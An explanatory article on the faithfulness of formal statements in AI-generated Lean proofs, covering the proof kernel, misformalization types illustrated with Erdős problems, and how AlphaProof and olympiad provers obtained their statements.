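# Do AI-generated formal proofs prove the theorems they are said to prove? The faithfulness of formal statements

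## What does a proof checker check, and what does it leave to the reader?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but in practice there are far too many steps.

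AI systems now write formal proofs, and in 2026 they produced them for some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. The reader still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind or the press release describes, which specialists call the question of faithfulness. Announcements tend to treat the computer's check as if it settled this question too.

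Most of the AI-written proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Older proof assistants include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says the main reason to choose Lean is Mathlib, the community's library of definitions and theorems, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By Hales's count, Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can cite any of them, so it can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, without proving it again. Because human experts check what is added, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says readers can trust the library in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

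### Statements, proofs and "sorry"

A Lean theorem consists of a name, a statement and a proof, in that order. *The Math Is Haunted*, a tutorial on the programming blog overreacted, starts from about the smallest example possible:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. Here the proof is missing, and the placeholder `sorry` makes Lean treat the statement as proved. The line compiles with a warning, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed code, but it would also compile if the statement were `2 = 3`. Mathematicians often use `sorry` to sketch a long argument before filling in the parts, or to publish a problem for others to solve. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and several universities, contains 7,559 statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures,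 with a `sorry` where the proof would go.

A false statement can compile in Lean, just as a false English sentence can be grammatical. A statement is an object of type `Prop`, short for proposition, and its symbols only have to fit together. Every variable needs a type, and the two sides of an equation must be the same kind of thing. Lean also treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an item of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the item has that type. A false statement is a type with no items, so no code can produce a proof of it as long as Lean's logic is consistent.

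The part of Lean that does this checking is the kernel. People rarely build the items by hand. They write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", and Lean's outer layers expand these into a fully spelled-out proof. Language models work the same way. None of that machinery has to be reliable, because the kernel goes through the finished product again from the start. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture from 2026, puts the kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code and names the design principle, the de Bruijn criterion: trust rests on the small kernel alone, and the AI that proposed the proof may be as buggy as it likes. (The kernel is software too, and Lean's has had a bug of its own.)

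A proof can look complete but cite a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. Lean's editor shows a double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and Lean's reference manual warns that the tick appears even in this case. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so `sorryAx` appears in the list if any part of the proof relies on a `sorry`.

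A complete proof in ordinary mathematics normally depends on at most three axioms, all standard in Lean. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice, picks an element from any nonempty type. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when they are grouped together, as 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. Any other axiom needs an explanation. It may be an assumption that the author added, in which case the theorem holds only relative to that assumption. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) likewise describes a successful check as establishing the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

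Lean's logic itself gives little cause for worry. Earlier work had shown that Lean's system is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory (ZFC) is consistent together with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved something closer to what a user of Lean wants to know. They showed that any formula of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that extended set theory. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a formula.

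### A line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* greater than 2. In his post of November 2026, Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that imports Mathlib and attaches the name `FermatsLastTheorem` to this statement:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. The code compiles, but the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement, and it would have accepted the same line under the name `RiemannHypothesis`.

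The slip is easy to make, since many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and would read the line as correct. The repair is to write the missing word "positive" into the code:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The repaired statement must require both *a* and *b* to be positive. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are zero would not be enough, because *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1 also solves the equation. Requiring *c* to be positive too is redundant, but it does no harm and keeps the code close to Fermat's wording. The AI company Anthropic released a Lean proof of the theorem in September 2026. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the proof's final statement, which has the same conditions, requiring all three numbers to be greater than 0 and *n* to be at least 3.

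Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* instead builds the statement through a series of definitions. The first covers a single exponent over any semiring, roughly any system with addition and multiplication. The second specializes it to the natural numbers, and the third covers all exponents from 3 up. This is good library design, but a reader who meets the theorem in use may see only a name. On Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page, in a list of problems for provers, the entire statement is the single word `FermatLastTheorem`. Its meaning depends on the definitions behind that word. Over the real numbers, for instance, the claim is false for *n* = 3, since 1³ + 1³ is the cube of the cube root of 2.

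Anyone who tried to prove Buzzard's faulty line would have found the mistake, because no proof of it exists. Attempting a proof doesn't expose the mistake when the wrong statement happens to be true. If the code had covered only *n* = 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove, Lean would have accepted the proof, but it would have been wrong to announce that a computer had verified Fermat's Last Theorem. The lecture on autoformalization gives a more extreme example, in which "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes a Lean theorem about primes that are equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. The kernel accepts a two-step proof of it.

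### The chain from claim to verdict

Between what a mathematician means and what the kernel reports there are several steps, and the machine covers only the later ones.

| From | To | What checks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | Informal statement, in ordinary mathematical language | The author, referees and other readers |
| Informal statement | Formal statement, with every definition it depends on | Someone who understands both; Lean checks only that the code is well formed |
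| Formal statement | Formal proof | The kernel, at every step |
| Formal proof | Verdict, with the list of axioms | The verdict is as good as the kernel's own code; other checkers can repeat the test |

The first step can go wrong or leave something out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." This is strictly false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. Human readers add "nonempty" without noticing. A word-for-word translation into Lean is also false, so a translator has to depart from the text to state what the author meant.

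Most of the dispute about AI-written proofs concerns the second step. A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses the same mathematical claim as the intended informal one. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness as preserving the meaning of the informal source, and they stress that compiling is not enough. *Formal Conjectures* defines a *misformalization* as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. Two statements can be true in the same circumstances without making the same claim. Any two proved theorems trivially imply each other, so 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent in that sense to Fermat's Last Theorem, though nobody would accept one as a translation of the other.

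*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) argues that a formal statement must contain every essential claim of the original, because a later proof has to establish all of them and cannot establish any that the statement omits.

A person who knows Lean can do this comparison in a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but other statements take much more work. Buzzard cites a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Mathlib does not yet have the necessary concepts, so the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines of additional code, any of which could contain a mistake like a forgotten zero. Open problems also have no proof to formalize, so the formalizer can't catch a misstatement by finding that the argument fails in some trivial case. *Formal Conjectures* calls it "notoriously difficult" to state a problem correctly under those conditions.

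According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

### Autoformalization

Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into formal code, covers two different tasks. The first is translating the statement, which requires judgement, because a program can't establish that the translation is right just by compiling it. The second is finding a proof of a fixed statement. This may require an enormous search, but testing each candidate takes little computation. According to the lecture, the kernel certifies that the proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what was intended.

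Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, draw a slightly different distinction, between two translation tasks. In the easier one, the theorem has already been translated faithfully, and the AI has to translate a written proof into Lean. It succeeds if the code compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The harder task is to translate a whole text so that every definition, theorem and proof keeps its meaning. They warn that success at the easier task does not show that the written proof was correct, since the AI may have changed the argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats faithfulness to the written reasoning as a separate property of a proof. This property matters to readers who want to know whether a paper's argument holds up, but a faithful statement with any valid proof is enough to show that the theorem is true.

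For decades people did all of this work by hand. Hales, who had proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, spent about 20 work-years with collaborators on a formal version of roughly 500,000 lines. According to the survey of earlier work in *SemantEq* (2026), early attempts at automation applied neural machine translation to statements in 2018, and by 2022 large language models could translate from a handful of examples. Hales dates autoformalization as a practical tool to 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, though humans had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering most of a standard textbook, in two weeks. Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions in March, and in May a group at Meta released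 formalizations of large parts of 26 textbooks. Fermat's Last Theorem followed on September 4. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, in 11 days. In late October the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which has about 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 24 days. In November Taylor published instructions that, he writes, let any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier AI model verify their own results.

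## In what ways can a formal statement miss the theorem?

The forgotten zero in Buzzard's line about Fermat's Last Theorem is one of several common slips. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misformalizations in that collection, and the paper sorts them into three levels by where the error arose. At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer got it wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement is accurate but lacks detail that the code needs. At the *source* level, the informal statement isn't what its author intended. The paper divides these levels into six types.

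| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the formalizer expected | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaves differently from its textbook namesake | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The code has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a hypothesis that the text contains | 140 |
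| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text relies on conventions that experts supply for themselves | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later authors repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291, or 87%. They are the easiest for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject to fix, since the source contains the correct statement. Gaps and typos in a source are harder for such a person to fix and presumably harder to notice, so the counts in the bottom rows may be low partly because the people checking didn't know the subject.

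### Slips in translation

Nearly half the statements in the collection come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician, which Thomas Bloom catalogues by number on a website. Problem 1054 concerns a function *f*. For a whole number *n*, *f*(*n*) is the smallest *m* such that adding up the smallest few divisors of *m* gives exactly *n*. For example, *f*(9) = 15, because the three smallest divisors of 15 are 1, 3 and 5. (OEIS's *A167485*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists the first values.) One part of the problem is whether the ratio *f*(*n*)/*n* gets arbitrarily large, or in technical terms whether its limit superior is infinite. Here is the formal version before and after its correction, with `⊤` standing for infinity:

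```
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)     -- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤     -- after
```

The two lines differ only in the position of a bracket. In the corrected line, Lean takes the limit superior of the ratios and compares it with infinity. In the earlier line, the comparison is inside the bracket, so each *n* gives a claim, "*f*(*n*)/*n* equals infinity", instead of a number. Lean accepts this because it orders propositions by implication and can take a limit superior of them too. The result means that *f*(*n*)/*n* equals infinity for infinitely many *n*. This is plainly false, since *f*(*n*) is always an ordinary whole number, so an open question about growth has been replaced by one that is easy to answer. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1054*, the documentation of the Lean file, still had the bracket in the wrong place in November 2025.

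Syntactic errors like this one are rare. Semantic errors are more than ten times as common, and they usually come from some corner of a definition that a human reader would never consider. Take the phrase "all coefficients of *f* are odd", for a polynomial *f*:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)              -- before
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)    -- after
```

A person looking at 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 sees three coefficients, all odd. Mathlib assigns the polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those from *x*³ onwards are all 0, which is even. If a formal definition requires every one of these coefficients to be odd, no polynomial satisfies it, so any theorem that uses it to express "if all coefficients of *f* are odd" is vacuous.

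A definition of polynomial growth failed at a single number. Some groups (sets with an operation such as addition, in which every element has an inverse) are infinite but can be built up from finitely many generators. The growth function counts how many elements one can reach in at most *n* steps, and a group has polynomial growth if this count stays below some *C* · *nᵈ*. The integers are the simplest infinite example. Starting from 0 and taking steps of size 1 in either direction, one can reach 2*n* + 1 integers, which is at most 3*n* as soon as *n* is at least 1. The original definition demanded the bound for *n* = 0 as well:

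```
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d    -- before
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d    -- after
```

When *n* = 0, the count is 1, because zero steps reach only the starting point. But if *d* is at least 1, the bound *C* · *n*^*d* is 0 for every *C*, so it fails. If *d* is 0, the bound can hold at *n* = 0 because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1, but it is then a constant, so the group must be finite. The code with "polynomial growth" in its name therefore described only finite groups.

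In Erdős Problem 274 the trouble came from a library definition. The question is whether a group can be split exactly into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The formalizer used Mathlib's `Partition`, which works for any kind of object that can be combined into larger ones. Combining sets means taking their union. Combining subgroups means taking the subgroup they *generate*, which can be much larger. On a clock with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the whole clock, because 3 + 4 leads to 1. They therefore count as a partition in Mathlib's sense. But their union misses 1 and 5, and both contain 0. The repaired version defines an exact covering from scratch and requires the union to be everything:

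```
⋃ i, reps i • (parts i : Set G) = Set.univ
```

*OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many conjectures language models can turn into theorems, rates conjectures about integer sequences as relatively low in risk for this reason. They mostly involve integers and elementary operations, with no long chain of library definitions underneath. (Problem 1054 is about integers too, but its limit superior brings in more of the library.)

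The largest group of errors, misrepresentation, doesn't depend on any peculiarity of Lean. The formalizer drops a hypothesis or puts a quantifier in the wrong place. Erdős Problem 944 is about colouring the vertices of a graph (a network of vertices joined by edges) so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem is to find, for every *k* from 4 up, a graph that needs exactly *k* colours and has some further properties.

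```
∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), …                  -- before
∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), …     -- after
```

In the earlier version, a declaration elsewhere in the file fixes the set of vertices `V` before *k* is chosen. If `V` has ten elements, no graph on it needs eleven colours, so the claim fails. In the later version, the set of vertices can depend on *k*, as Erdős meant.

### Why 5 − 10 is 0 in Lean

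Many semantic errors stem from Lean's design decision to make functions *total*, which means that they return a value of the declared type for every input of the right type. Subtracting one natural number from another must therefore give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the second is larger. Lean's reference manual gives the example 8 − 20 = 0. It also lists 5 / 0 = 0, because dividing by 0 gives 0, and 21 / 5 = 4, because division of natural numbers discards the remainder. The documentation page *Natural numbers* includes a one-word proof of the theorem `5 - 10 = 0`, although the same subtraction gives −5 over the integers.

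Users call these invented results junk values. In a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), Buzzard argues that the alternatives, such as functions that sometimes return nothing, are harder to work with, and that junk values do no harm because Lean's subtraction is a new function that extends the usual one. His standard example of their convenience, from another Lean community thread, is the rule (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c*. For rational numbers it holds in Lean even when *c* is 0, since both sides are then 0, so nobody has to check that *c* is nonzero. In a Lean community thread of January 2026, James Hanson objected to the way Lean's users defend junk values. He argued that mathematicians talk about undefined quantities all the time, so Lean's users can't claim that its treatment of 1/0 follows ordinary practice.

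Both can be right, because junk values are a much smaller problem in proofs than in statements. In a proof, the rule "dividing by *c* and then multiplying by *c* changes nothing" requires that *c* is not 0, and the kernel accepts the step only if that condition is proved. A statement has no such condition unless the formalizer writes one. For example, the sum 1 + 2 + … + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the code `n * (n + 1) / 2` correctly gives 6 for *n* = 3. The code `n / 2 * (n + 1)` looks equivalent but gives 1 × 4 = 4, because division of natural numbers rounds down.

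The types in a formal statement can also change its meaning. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2`, which is 0 for natural numbers and 1 for rational numbers. When a problem asks the solver to fill in an answer, that answer could change the meaning of the question if its type were left open, so the benchmark fixes the type beforehand.

The function *f* in Problem 1054 also has junk values. No number's smallest divisors add up to 2 or 5, so in Lean *f*(2) and *f*(5) are 0. The designers recorded both facts as small test theorems next to the problem. Neither value affects a question about large *n*.

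### When the text leaves something out

Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of open problems. In number 58, he takes two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 elements, and asks whether some sum of an element of *A* and an element of *B* must be composite, meaning a product of two smaller numbers. A literal translation covers every *N* from 1 up, and it fails at *N* = 1, where both sets can be {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime. Green was asking about large *N*, as anyone in the field would assume.

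```
∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) …                  -- before
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, …       -- after
```

The second line begins "for all sufficiently large *N*". The source doesn't include these words, but the formal statement needs them to be faithful. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system for building Lean libraries from mathematical papers. Its rules explicitly let a formalizer write out an assumption that the surrounding text supplies unambiguously, without counting this as a departure from the source.

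The counts in the table depend on some judgement calls, because "unambiguously" can be hard to apply. For example, Bloom's website had "subgraph" in Erdős Problem 128 where Erdős's paper has "induced subgraph". An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the chosen vertices, while a subgraph may drop some, and the problem becomes trivial if arbitrary subgraphs are allowed. *Formal Conjectures* counts this as an implicit convention but says it could equally be a reporting error. The Lean statement also had a misplaced quantifier.

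### When the source is wrong

Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. Write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of natural numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ for the next two infinite sizes. Erdős and András Hajnal asked in 1968 whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs *at most* ℵ₀ colours. When Erdős repeated the question in a paper of 1969, "at most ℵ₀" had become "ℵ₀". An internal draft of the Lean file followed the later wording:

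```
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀     -- before
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀     -- after
```

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding proofs in Lean, then found a trivial proof that no such graph exists. Under the condition, any ℵ₁ vertices can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. There are far more vertices than colours, so some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of the vertices. No edge joins any two of those, so the subgraph on them needs only one colour, but the condition requires exactly ℵ₀. Readers of Bloom's website had already found an even easier argument for subgraphs that may omit edges. The repository's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918*, now calls the equals sign "a likely typo".

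The draft accurately translated a published sentence, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault. Finding it required either consulting the 1968 paper or noticing that the proof was suspiciously easy. The only mathematical error among the 291, in Erdős Problem 728, was also found because the problem as written omitted a condition and was trivial without it.

Formalizing has improved some of the original problem statements. In Problem 978, *f* is a polynomial of degree *k* with integer coefficients that doesn't factor into smaller polynomials. The original question was whether, for infinitely many *n*, no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides *f*(*n*). After several attempts at a Lean version, three conditions were added: *k* is greater than 3, *k* is not a power of two, and no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides every value of *f*.

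A small example shows why the last condition is necessary. The polynomial *f*(*n*) = *n*⁵ − 5*n*³ + 4*n* + 8 doesn't factor, and its value is always 8 more than the product of the five consecutive numbers from *n* − 2 to *n* + 2. That product is divisible by 8, since it includes two consecutive even numbers, and so *f*(*n*) is too. Here *k* − 2 is 3, and 2³ divides every value, so *f*(*n*) is never 3-power-free.

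The Lean file took longer to get right. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* had *k* − 1 in place of *k* − 2 in the last condition. The polynomial above satisfies that version, because 2⁴ doesn't divide 8, and it meets all the other conditions in the file, so the formal statement was still false after at least one round of repairs. The wording in *Formal Conjectures* has the correct exponent but is arguably slightly too restrictive, because with the last condition in place, the problem doesn't require excluding every power of two. That exclusion rules out *n*⁴ + 2, the example that came with the original question, which the Lean file has to state separately.

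### What a proof is worth when the statement is off

The six types describe how an error arose. For someone reading an announcement, the formal statement's relation to the intended theorem matters more, and errors of the same type can differ completely in that relation.

| Formal statement | What a proof shows | What a disproof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The theorem is true | The theorem is false |
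| Stronger than the theorem | The theorem is true, and more | Nothing about the theorem |
| Weaker than the theorem | Part of the theorem is true | The theorem is false |
| Vacuous | Nothing about the theorem | No disproof exists |
| False, though the theorem may be true | No proof exists | The translation is wrong |
| Unrelated | Nothing about the theorem | Nothing about the theorem |

The rows overlap a little. For example, a vacuous statement is an extreme case of a weaker one, and a stronger statement can be false. Any two proved theorems imply each other, so "stronger" and "weaker" have to refer to an implication that a reader can see by a short argument.

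A formal statement with an extra hypothesis is weaker than the theorem, and one with a missing hypothesis is stronger. If a proof never uses the extra hypothesis, it also proves the statement without it. This happened with the AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 124, whose formal version had an unintended extra hypothesis.

A faulty definition can make a theorem weaker or stronger, depending on where the theorem uses it. If the definition of polynomial growth that applied only to finite groups is used in a hypothesis, as in "every group of polynomial growth has property X", the theorem covers only finite groups and is much weaker than the original. If it is used in the conclusion, as in "every group with property X has polynomial growth", the theorem becomes stronger, and false if the integers have property X. To know what the error does, a reader has to check every theorem that uses the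 definition.

A false formal statement cannot be proved, but it can still mislead when the question is open. When the answer to a problem is unknown, the solver in *Formal Conjectures* may prove either the statement or its negation, and a proof of the negation looks like the answer "no". Anyone who had run a prover on the version of Problem 1054 with the misplaced bracket could have received a checked proof that the limit superior is not infinite, in a file that gave Erdős's original question in English just above it. The project requires a person to inspect any result on an open conjecture before it counts.

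*Formal Conjectures* includes an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simpler supporting results, in which 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as stated. The other three were weaker than the intended claims, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. Only these three errors would have let a proof count for more than it should. The sample is small, however, and a weak but true statement is the error an auditor can most easily miss, because nothing goes wrong when someone proves it.

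### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* puts its example, "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", into Lean in three ways. All three compile. In each, `K` is a compact set of real numbers and `f` is continuous on it, and apart from that they read, in condensed form:

```
(A)  K.Nonempty → ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
(B)               ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
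(C)  K.Nonempty → ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

According to the paper, (A) is faithful, (B) is false, and (C) is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. The verdict on (A) is right if the English sentence comes from a first course in analysis, where "set" means a set of real numbers. But the sentence doesn't specify its context, and in a topology textbook "compact set" would cover far more general spaces, so (A) would be only a special case.

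(B) translates the English sentence word for word. It fails on the empty set, so the paper is right to call it false. The paper labels the error "hypothesis omission", but in the classification of *Formal Conjectures* it would be an implicit convention, since the English sentence doesn't say "nonempty" either. (B) is stronger than (A), so a proof of (B) would also have proved the theorem, but no such proof exists because (B) is false.

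Version (C) has its quantifiers in the wrong order. In (A), a single *x* must satisfy *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every *y*, but (C) lets each *y* have its own *x*, and *x* = *y* always works. The proof is therefore trivial and uses none of the hypotheses. The conclusion holds even for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no maximum. The paper is right that a proof of (C) contributes nothing to the theorem, but "unrelated" is a little too strong, because (C) is a weaker statement that follows from (A). Many sets and functions satisfy the hypotheses of (C), so it isn't vacuous in the strict sense, and a check for contradictory hypotheses would not find the error.

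The paper misclassifies another of its examples. The informal theorem is that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean candidate replaced groups with monoids, which don't need to have inverses. The paper classes this as "convention drift", a difference in convention that doesn't affect what can be proved, on the grounds that the statement uses only the monoid structure. Its main method passes the candidate as faithful, and only a separate comparison of types flags the mismatch. But the theorem depends on inverses, and the monoid version, which is stronger, is false. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (*a*, *b*) to *a* + *b* is a homomorphism of monoids under addition. Its kernel is trivial because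 only (0, 0) goes to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

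## Where did AlphaProof and the olympiad provers get their formal statements?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on Lean statements that a language model had written, far too many for people to check. For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2024, people wrote its statements by hand. Harmonic and ByteDance also relied on people to write the statements for the 2025 olympiad. A mistake in a statement does little harm in training, but it can make a reported result worthless.

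### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof combines a language model with the reinforcement learning algorithm AlphaZero. It needed a huge supply of problems to practise on, but people had written few in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says the company fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean, then used it to formalize about one million problems. The press release *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that this produced about 80 million formal statements, or some 80 per problem. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread in the Lean community's chat, Jason Rute summarized a talk on the system by David Silver of Google DeepMind. By his account, the team formalized each problem in many ways and accepted versions whether they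 were true or false, because both were valid problems.

AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of these statements, and learned from each proof that Lean verified. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) gives the full account, and its supplement lists the settings. In the main training run, the disproof rate was 50%. Each failure raised the search budget for a statement by 17%, from 250 simulations to a cap of 16,000, reached after 27 failures. The weights for choosing what to practise on were 1 for "interesting" statements, 0.1 for undecided ones, 0.001 for fully proved ones and 0 for disproved ones.

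With this setup, most unfaithful statements do little harm. The reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof of the statement or its negation, not on whether the statement matches the original wording. If a mistranslation is false, AlphaProof practices disproving it, and the statement then drops out. A vacuous statement is usually easy to prove and almost never comes back. A statement that is true but different from the original is simply another problem. Mistranslations that AlphaProof can't prove or disprove do more harm, because they keep some weight and can use up many searches.

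The first problem of the 2024 olympiad shows why the same mistake would matter in a reported result. It asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Suppose a formalizer made α an integer instead of a real number. Rounding would then have no effect, and the sum would be α*n*(*n* + 1)/2. This is a multiple of *n* whenever α is even, and *n* = 2 rules out every odd α, because 3α is then odd. The answer is still the even integers, but the proof takes only two lines, because the hard part of the original problem was excluding numbers that aren't integers. The altered problem would be fine for practice, but a company that announced its proof as a solution to the olympiad problem would be making a false claim, even though the kernel accepted the proof and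 the answer matched the official one.

During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variants of the hardest problems, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from the results. Nobody intended these variants as faithful translations, and only a proof of the original statement counted as a solution.

Harmonic's system Aristotle drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean (Harmonic Team, 2025). The team says these translations typically contain errors. A badly stated lemma can waste time, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean's kernel checks the whole proof.

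Harmonic still screens its training data for faithfulness to some extent. When a problem comes with an informal proof, an automated judge compares the formal proof with it, and the team discards formal proofs that don't match. Training a prover mostly on degenerate statements would presumably make it better at proving only that kind of statement.

Google DeepMind also measured how well its formalizer translated problems, using an internal benchmark of 50 from the IMO and 50 from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The supplement lists the problems but doesn't give the scores. Even a high score would be weak evidence of how well the formalizer translates research mathematics, where a statement may depend on long chains of definitions.

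### The 2024 olympiad

The IMO is an annual six-problem competition for school students. In 2024, people translated the organizers' problems into formal language before the systems started work. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled Problem 4, on geometry. It works outside Lean, but it also received a formalized version of its problem. Neither system solved Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics.

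Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point below the threshold for gold. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. No AI had reached medal level before, but provers soon did better. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* reports Lean proofs of the first five problems of the 2025 olympiad in 16.5 hours, and Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports Lean proofs of all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

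Myers was unusually well placed to notice a mistranslation, because before the contest he had written his own Lean statements of every non-geometry problem on the shortlist. Soon after the contest, he submitted to Mathlib his own formal solutions of the three problems that AlphaProof had solved. Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind believed that Myers had written these without consulting the company's versions. If he was right, readers can compare two independent translations of each problem.

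Google DeepMind never released its formal statements of Problems 3 and 5, as Wieser confirmed, so outsiders can't tell whether AlphaProof failed at the real problems or at faulty versions of them. Myers warned that it is easy to make a mistake in stating a problem like Problem 5 without formalizing a solution at the same time. He had posted his own statement of it, and he found no mistakes in that statement when he completed a full formal solution in November 2024.

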